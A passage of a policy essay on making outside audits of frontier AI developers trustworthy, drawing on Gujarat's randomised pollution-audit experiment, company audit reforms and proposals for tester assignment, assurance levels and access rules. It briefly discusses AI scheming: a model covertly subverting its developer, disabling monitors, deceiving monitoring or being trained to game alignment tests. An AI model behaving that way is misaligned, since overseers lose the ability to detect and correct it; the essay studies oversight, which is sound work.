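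Developers' own reports often use verbal grades where a rule would need a number. The contents page of Anthropic's August report includes claims that one kind of hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that the resulting harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the grade for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low" between the company's first two reports. The size of that increase depends on how the grades are defined. If "very low" meant one chance in a thousand, the risk would have risen fiftyfold if "low" meant one in twenty, but only doubled if it meant one in five hundred.

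Apollo Research wants developers to state safety claims that testers can verify or falsify, an approach it says builds on auditing in other high-stakes industries. Its interest is in scheming, which here means a model covertly working against its developer. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

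1. Training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developer.
2. Strong evaluations, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. The developer would detect any reasoning about subversion.

A tester could disprove the claim about internal use with one example from the company's logs, even if it worded its report politely. It could test the claim about detection by planting examples of subversive reasoning and counting how many the company's monitors catch, though someone would still have to decide whether catching 95 out of 100 counts as success. The claim about evaluations is less definite, since a developer could argue for months about whether an evaluation was "strong".

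Softened findings are easier to spot when a tester has agreed to examine a precise claim. The tester then has to conclude that the claim is true, false or not established, and outsiders can notice if it doesn't. But the developer writes the claims and can soften them before testing begins. It might change "The model never attempted subversion" to "Our monitors recorded no attempts", which a company with very poor monitors could also truthfully say.

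Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing companies' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are so imprecise and the methods of measuring the danger so unsettled. A developer might report good scores on a test of a model's alignment, but its training may simply have taught the model to do well on such tests. A tester could then verify the scores exactly and learn almost nothing about the danger.

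She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk, finding ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Developers would then learn each other's methods in enough detail to copy them. Outside scientists, who stand to gain much less from faster progress than company employees do, could join the debate about standards. Everyone could also judge whether the investigators were competent. Her example is METR's report on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which includes an appendix on methods, though not the prompts or code. She thinks a careful reader of it can interpret the incident about as well as she can.

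Cotra and Apollo disagree less than they seem to. Cotra wants enforceable standards eventually, and Apollo presents its principles as a minimal starting point. They differ mainly on whether anyone can yet write claims that accurately reflect the danger. Apollo's method seems workable now for narrow factual questions, such as whether a model ever tried to disable its monitors. For the overall chance of losing control of AI, Cotra is probably right that a precise verdict would give false confidence.

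Scientists can form their own views from published evidence, but under a law, somebody has to decide whether its conditions have been met. A developer facing a delay would cite every scientist who agreed with its reading of the evidence. Requiring a yes or no answer would not remove the uncertainty. In the invented trial, the tester would still have to decide whether a multiple of 2.25, with a wide margin of error, counts as a doubling.

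### Telling honest vagueness from convenient vagueness

A tester's grading process is better evidence of why it chose a word like "plausible" or "moderate" than the word itself. If the tester in the trial had published its grading rules beforehand, including how to handle disagreements between graders, a result of 1.9 would only be bad luck for the law. The same result would deserve much less trust if the tester had settled the four disputed cases after a call with the developer.

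A range of 1.3 to 4 also includes many values well above 2, and a candid tester would report its best estimate of 2.25 alongside the range. If every multiple seemed equally likely before the trial, on the logarithmic scale statisticians normally use for ratios, the result implies about a 65 per cent chance that the true figure is above 2. A report that called the effect only "uncertain" would hide that the model probably does cross the line.

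Another sign is whether the developer could easily have reduced the uncertainty. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that in February, Anthropic based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if those 16 had been a random sample and had all answered "no" to a question, as many as 17 per cent of the company's staff might still have said "yes". With 160 people, the figure would fall to about 2 per cent. METR recommended a bigger sample, neutral framing and more detailed answer options, which a company with thousands of employees could arrange without much effort. One weak survey suggests haste more than evasion, and Anthropic later gave METR much better evidence. A developer that kept relying on small surveys after such advice would be harder to excuse.

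Readers can also compare versions of the same document to see whether any claims became milder. In May, METR published its original review of Anthropic's February report together with an updated one, and recommended that people read the original. Each version included an appendix on how the two differed. The gap between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report became known only because an outsider had read both. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would also let evaluators publish how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's staff.

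Enough reports would reveal patterns that no single report can show. A cluster of results just below a threshold is suspicious, as are factory pollution readings clustered just under the legal limit. Researchers could also check what a tester's words have meant in practice. If 30 of the 40 dangers that a tester had called "plausible" later proved real, officials could read its next "plausible" as roughly a 75 per cent chance. So far, there are far too few reports on frontier AI for either check.

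Buck describes a dilemma in interpreting vague findings. If testers give their best guess when a developer discloses little, a developer with something bad to hide does better by staying vague. If they assume the worst, the developer can dismiss the score as uninformed, particularly to its own employees. AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers on safety, at first marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind, who knew more about the company's security than the raters did, said this made the ratings less credible.

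## Rules that keep findings binding without letting developers choose the result

The best evidence that new rules can stop a client from influencing its examiner's verdict comes from a two-year randomised experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment, which the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

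### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more heavily polluting plants to have an outside audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. Under the original system, the plant chose and paid the auditor, even though a bad report could lead to a fine or closure.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 to carry out at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

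The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put about half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges turned up unannounced and repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
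4. In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The half whose readings best matched the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter received 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors that such checks were possible. They found 44 per cent of readings above the legal limit, while the auditors had reported only about 16 per cent. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors reported 73 per cent of plants just below the limit, while the engineers found 19 per cent in that range.

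Under the new rules, the gap almost closed. The engineers found roughly 38 per cent of readings above the limit, and auditors reported about 33 per cent. False passes fell by about 80 per cent.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. So the improvement did not depend on better auditors joining the scheme.

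The plants also polluted less, by 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme readings. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases above ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the plant expected a severe penalty. The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate by roughly a third to a half.

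Assigning an honest auditor doesn't help if the plant can skip the audit. About three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, under both the old rules and the new ones. Some had closed or were exempt, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding the audit under the old rules.

### Why the four changes are hard to separate

The lottery applied the changes together, and the sample was too small to test each one alone. Some of them would probably have failed alone. If a fund had paid the auditors but plants had chosen them, auditors would still have won work by being known as lenient. If the researchers had assigned auditors but nobody had checked their readings, a plant could have bribed its auditor, or the auditor could have kept the larger fee and made up the numbers as before.

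There are some clues about the separate effects. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, interrupting a downward trend. That suggests the bonus helped, though something else might have changed at the start of that year. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, presumably because they realised that someone might check their work there too.

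Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They warn that the effect could fade over a longer period if, for example, the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

Gujarat adopted much of the package statewide in 2015. J-PAL describes software that assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor regulators can choose who audits a plant. J-PAL gives results only for the experiment, so the statewide scheme may be working better or worse than the experiment did. 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the evaluation, attributes the reform partly to unusual politics. The courts were already supervising pollution control, citizens were campaigning, and even the plants and auditors agreed that the old system did not work.

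AI testing differs from pollution testing in ways that affect all four changes. Two teams with the same instruments should get similar readings from the same chimney, so a large gap suggests that someone cheated, but two honest AI testers can disagree about whether a model would help a terrorist. Paying for accuracy also requires someone to learn the right answer soon afterwards. An overseer could get around this by giving testers some models with faults planted by researchers, then counting how many each tester found and reported. In Quartz's *India cut pollution by not letting the polluters pay to be audited*, Ryan, one of the researchers who ran the experiment, advised regulators to assign auditors where they can. He thought the advice less relevant in the United States, where automatic equipment often measures emissions. Some AI checks could also run automatically, such as confirming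 that the released model is the one the tester examined, but most of the hard questions still need judgement.

### What reforms of company audits achieved

The main reforms of American company audits left the choice of auditor with the company. In every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. The reforms still give some idea of what milder rules can do.

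Public notice of auditor changes is the least burdensome of these rules. Lennox nevertheless found opinion shopping in the United States while the notice rule was in force. The rule also does not cover moves between offices of the same audit firm, which some companies have used to avoid going-concern opinions. The main harm it causes is suspicion of companies that have good reasons to switch, like those in Dye's model.

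Audit committees have hired the auditors of American listed companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Choi and colleagues and Desai and colleagues still found shopping among troubled companies after the Act, even though committees had earlier approved far fewer of the dismissals that Lennox attributed to shopping than of other dismissals. Directors of a failing company may want a clean opinion nearly as much as its managers do. An AI developer's board would have a similar conflict before an important launch.

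The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects samples of auditors' work. Choi and colleagues found only a temporary drop in shopping after inspections began. The board may have frightened auditors only until they learned what inspectors looked for, or the drop may have had another cause. Companies pay for the board through a compulsory fee. Inspections may also lead auditors to put their effort into the paperwork that inspectors read.

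Limits on the other services an auditor can sell to a client address a different reward for leniency. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned more from Enron for consulting and other work than for the audit, so an honest audit report could have cost it both kinds of income. The Act introduced these limits together with the new committees and inspections, so their effect is hard to isolate. The limits also make a company pay a second firm to learn things about the company that its auditor already knows.

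The theoretical case for rotation, which forces a company to change auditors after a set number of years, is stronger than it first seems. An auditor in its final year has no future fees from the client to protect, and American auditors gave more going-concern opinions in their final year with a client. Three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation of audit firms before the 2002 Act, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat's old system already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and most violations still went unreported. A departing auditor's next client also wanted a lenient auditor. The main drawback of rotation is lost knowledge, which Lennox found made British audit reports less accurate. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years where a client takes a long time to understand, as a frontier developer surely does.

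### Taking the choice away from AI developers

Kalkar and colleagues propose something close to the Gujarat package for IVOs, the outside bodies that would assess AI systems under several American laws and bills. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a fund administrator would choose, assign and pay the testers. Neither developers nor testers would have any role in governing the fund. American drug regulation is a partial precedent. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products.

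Testers would bid for each job by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the methods and the evidence they need. The administrator would first check that a bidder was competent and secure and had no conflicts of interest, and only then compare prices. It would pay testers at milestones, such as delivery of the evidence, whatever they found. The administrator would not see the findings, so it could not favour testers that gave convenient ones. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original tester could veto.

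Under the proposal, a committee would choose among bids, whereas Gujarat's software draws a name. A committee can match a biologist to a biological question, but people can also lobby it. A random draw from a short list of qualified testers would keep most of the benefit of each method. Unlike Gujarat's system, the proposal has no bonus for accuracy. It sensibly bars paying testers more for finding more failures, because testers with that incentive would exaggerate.

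In the worked example, assigning developers at random to the strict and the lenient tester would let 6 unsafe models through under a binding rule, compared with 10 if every developer shopped between them. If a second strict tester then rechecked a fifth of the passes, it would catch only about one of the 6 and would wrongly fail one or two safe models. As in Gujarat, rechecks would have to work mostly by making the lenient tester afraid of being caught, so they would do little about a tester that is lenient because it lacks skill.

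Kalkar and colleagues would let a developer object to its assigned tester if the tester has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a needed qualification. That is fair, but if only two testers are qualified, a successful objection to one amounts to choosing the other. A developer would have good reason to search a strict tester's staff list for personal or past employment ties that it could cite as conflicts. The rules would need to limit objections or check every tester for conflicts by the same standard before the draw.

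The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks for much less. It says evaluators embedded in a company should not be owned by a frontier developer, receive payment that depends on their findings or have "other significant commercial business" with the company. Anthropic announced its evaluation partnership with Accenture on the day the letter came out, and Accenture's large business installing Claude would seem to breach the last condition. The letter also asks developers to embed several organisations with different expertise, which would reduce the influence of any one lenient tester, but developers would still choose all of them. The letter is addressed to companies, and a developer that disliked its terms could ignore them.

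### Stating how much a pass is worth

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed that auditors should state how much confidence each audit of a frontier developer justifies, and described four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain work and influence if such audits became compulsory, but the descriptions of the levels are fairly frank about what auditors would miss.

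| Level | Length | Main evidence | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the model, a few private documents, the company's word | Gaps between policy and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Deeper access to systems, internal records, staff interviews | Secret training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
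| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models, continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

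The levels would mainly help with restricted access. A developer that gave its tester three weeks and no internal records could still get a favourable report, but the report would have to be labelled "AAL-1". A law could then require AAL-2 before a release, which a shallower test would not satisfy. If the law required only "an independent audit", a developer could buy the cheapest level. The levels would do much less to prevent leniency, since a tester with full access to documents can still be too forgiving.

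Brundage and colleagues require that someone other than the developer pay testers only at AAL-3, which seems too late. Gujarat separated payment from the choice of tester for an ordinary pollution test, without any advanced monitoring, and developers may have the most influence at the lower levels, where testers depend most on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research on other ways to pay, including levies, insurers and funds run by a regulator, and they wanted progress by the end of 2026. They recommend none of these options because they see little evidence about which works.

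It also proposes a body modelled on the PCAOB to accredit AI auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who do it badly. The body could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. The overseer that Kalkar and colleagues propose would examine some audits at random, along with those where the stakes are highest and those that prompt credible complaints. The PCAOB's experience suggests that such a body should keep changing what it looks for.

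### When missing evidence cannot earn a pass

An auditor who can't get enough evidence about a company does not give it a clean opinion. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to follow established practice in such fields and draw adverse inferences when a developer refuses access without a good reason. Kalkar and colleagues would make "insufficient evidence" a valid result and have each report list separately what passed, what failed and what the tester could not assess.

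If a law delays a model only after an adverse finding, the model can still go on sale when testers report insufficient evidence. The law therefore has to bar the sale of any model that has not passed. A developer whose records would cause its model to fail then gains nothing by withholding them, because the model is delayed either way.

Honest companies with real secrets would also have to wait. In the earlier example of a hundred developers, 60 refused to open their records, and 40 of those had nothing alarming in them. All 60 would have to wait. Suppose 36 of the honest 40 agreed to open their records in a secure reading room with heavy penalties for leaks. Only 24 developers would then wait, including the 20 whose records contain something alarming.

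Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitrator make binding decisions in disputes over access. A developer that objected to a request would have to suggest another way to answer the question, an option large online platforms have under the European Union's Digital Services Act. This requirement would expose a developer that cited trade secrets but refused every safe way of showing them.

The same rule also changes who benefits from uncertainty. In the invented virus trial, the model's multiple was between 1.3 and 4. A law that acts only when a tester finds a doubling would probably let that model through, while a law that requires the tester to *rule out* a doubling would hold it back. If the true multiple were 1.3, a trial with about 140 people in each group would typically be enough to rule out a doubling, so a developer with a clearly safe model could afford to prove it. The developer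 would also want a larger and better trial, whereas under the first law it would do better with a small, inconclusive one.

Models close to the threshold would be at a disadvantage. If a model actually multiplied an amateur's chance of making a dangerous virus by 1.8, the trial would need about 2,000 people in each group, and the developer would probably add a filter instead of waiting for the result. That might be acceptable for a model that comes so close to doubling the chance.

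The rule would be unreasonable where no reliable test exists. Nobody can yet rule out hidden aims in a powerful model, so a law that required developers to do so would amount to a ban. Some people would welcome a ban, but legislators who want one should argue for it openly. Kalkar and colleagues would have testers disclose when no reliable method exists, and would phase in requirements as methods improve.

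### Separating the finding from the decision

Kalkar and colleagues describe findings as "evidence, not verdicts". The tester would report what it found, and a regulator or court would decide what happened to the model. This removes one reason for vague wording, because a tester may hesitate to write "substantial" if it knows the word will automatically stop a launch. If an official makes the decision, the tester can report a best estimate of 2.25 and explain the uncertainty.

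Gujarat shows that it is not enough to have auditors only report measurements and let the regulator decide on penalties. The auditors there falsified the measurements anyway, because everyone knew which results could lead to penalties.

An official can also do nothing. Manufacturers in Gujarat sued to end the audits on the grounds that the regulator had never used the reports. The state's High Court ruled against them in 2010 and ordered the regulator to act on what the audits found, according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016). An AI law could require the regulator to decide by a deadline and publish its reasons. The law would also have to specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. Letting the model go on sale at that point would give the developer a reason to delay the review, but continuing to block it could let an understaffed agency hold up a harmless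 model for months. One compromise is to pause the countdown whenever the developer is late with evidence, and let the release go ahead if the regulator is late.

Testers' wording would still need some protection. Kalkar and colleagues propose recording the test plan before testing begins, along with any later changes and the reasons for them. That makes it harder to reclassify unwelcome results after a call with the developer. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors at set points and would keep its comments on file. If the regulator also received the draft, it could see that "substantial" had been changed to "moderate" and ask why. The FRONTIER Act's simultaneous reporting to government and developer would have a similar effect.

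### Matching the rules to the responses

| Rule | Response it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body assigns the tester | Choosing a lenient tester | Leniency that all testers share; pressure on the assigning body |
| A common fund pays a flat fee | Rewarding leniency with the next contract | Job offers, free use of models and other business |
| A second tester rechecks a random sample | Leniency by the assigned tester | Mistakes that both testers make |
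| A stated assurance level | Passing off a shallow test as a deep one | A deep but forgiving test |
| No pass without evidence | Refusing access or leaving quietly | Records the developer never made; questions nobody thought to ask |
| A plan fixed before testing, with drafts on file | Softening the wording afterwards | A plan that was too narrow from the start |
| A regulator decides by a deadline | Pressing the tester to avoid a trigger word | Lobbying the regulator |

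A law that adopted only one of these rules might leave developers another way to get a favourable report. If it assigned testers but let developers limit access, a developer assigned a strict tester would show it less. If it required access but let developers choose their testers, a lenient tester could read everything and still pass the model. Assignment, separate payment and no pass without evidence seem the hardest rules to do without, because together they remove the two easiest ways to get a favourable report. Rechecks should come next, since no other rule on the list tests whether the assigned tester is any good.

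### Too few testers

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that only a few hundred people worked full-time on testing frontier AI for safety at specialised nonprofits and government bodies. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a model about every two months. At that rate, five developers would release about 30 models a year. METR's November study of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks. If every release needed four reviews of that size, each covering a different danger, the work would take about 73 people all year, or about 88 if second testers repeated a fifth of it.

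That is more than twice METR's staff, but not impossible. Finding enough people who know the subject and have no ties to the companies is harder. Company auditors commonly worry when one client pays more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. A tester that divided its work evenly among five developers would get 20 per cent from each, which is another argument for paying testers from a common fund. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics as auditors, and letting recent company employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no financial stake in the company.

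Assignment could also make developers worry more about their secrets, because they would not have chosen the testers and the same few testers would work for their rivals. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the overseer check each tester's security and that testers who mishandle secrets lose their licence.

### Who controls the assigning body

Once one body chooses every tester, influencing that body is worth more than influencing any single tester. Developers could press it to appoint lenient testers, or to set eligibility rules that only friendly firms could meet. Governments could also misuse the body by assigning the harshest tester to a developer they were in dispute with, or the gentlest to one they relied on.

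Brundage and colleagues would give their overseer several sources of funding and a board with a significant share of members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. They would also let several governments appoint and remove board members. Kalkar and colleagues suggest fixed terms and conflict-of-interest rules for the committee that assigns testers. These measures help, but Gujarat's approach is simpler and probably more robust. Once officials have agreed on who is qualified, a computer draws a name at random. People could still dispute who belongs on the list, but the list is public and changes slowly.

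### Delay, and release somewhere else

An AAL-2 audit takes months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Requiring a full audit of each release would greatly slow releases or push testers into hurried work. Brundage and colleagues suggest auditing slow-changing things like management once or twice a year, reviewing new models when they appear, and monitoring the rest automatically. A pass would lapse when the model or its safeguards changed significantly. Someone would still have to define a significant change, and a developer could split a large update into several small ones.

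Keeping testers inside the company between releases would reduce the delay, because they would already know its systems when a new model arrived. They would also get to know its staff, and people find it harder to fail the work of colleagues they like. A nonrenewable term of perhaps three years would give testers time to learn the systems, and they could not win a renewal by being lenient.

A harder limit is that a strict rule in one country gives a developer some reason to launch elsewhere first or to move its work. Most large developers would not want to give up American customers to avoid a $1 million audit, but a long delay could matter much more to them. The rule also would not stop a foreign developer from publishing its model's weights for anyone to download. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release, and secrecy and data laws on both sides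 would make such testing difficult to arrange.

Delaying a public launch also does not stop a company from using the model itself. If the main danger is that the model escapes its developer's control or speeds up the company's own research, that danger begins before release, so the obligation would have to begin with internal use.
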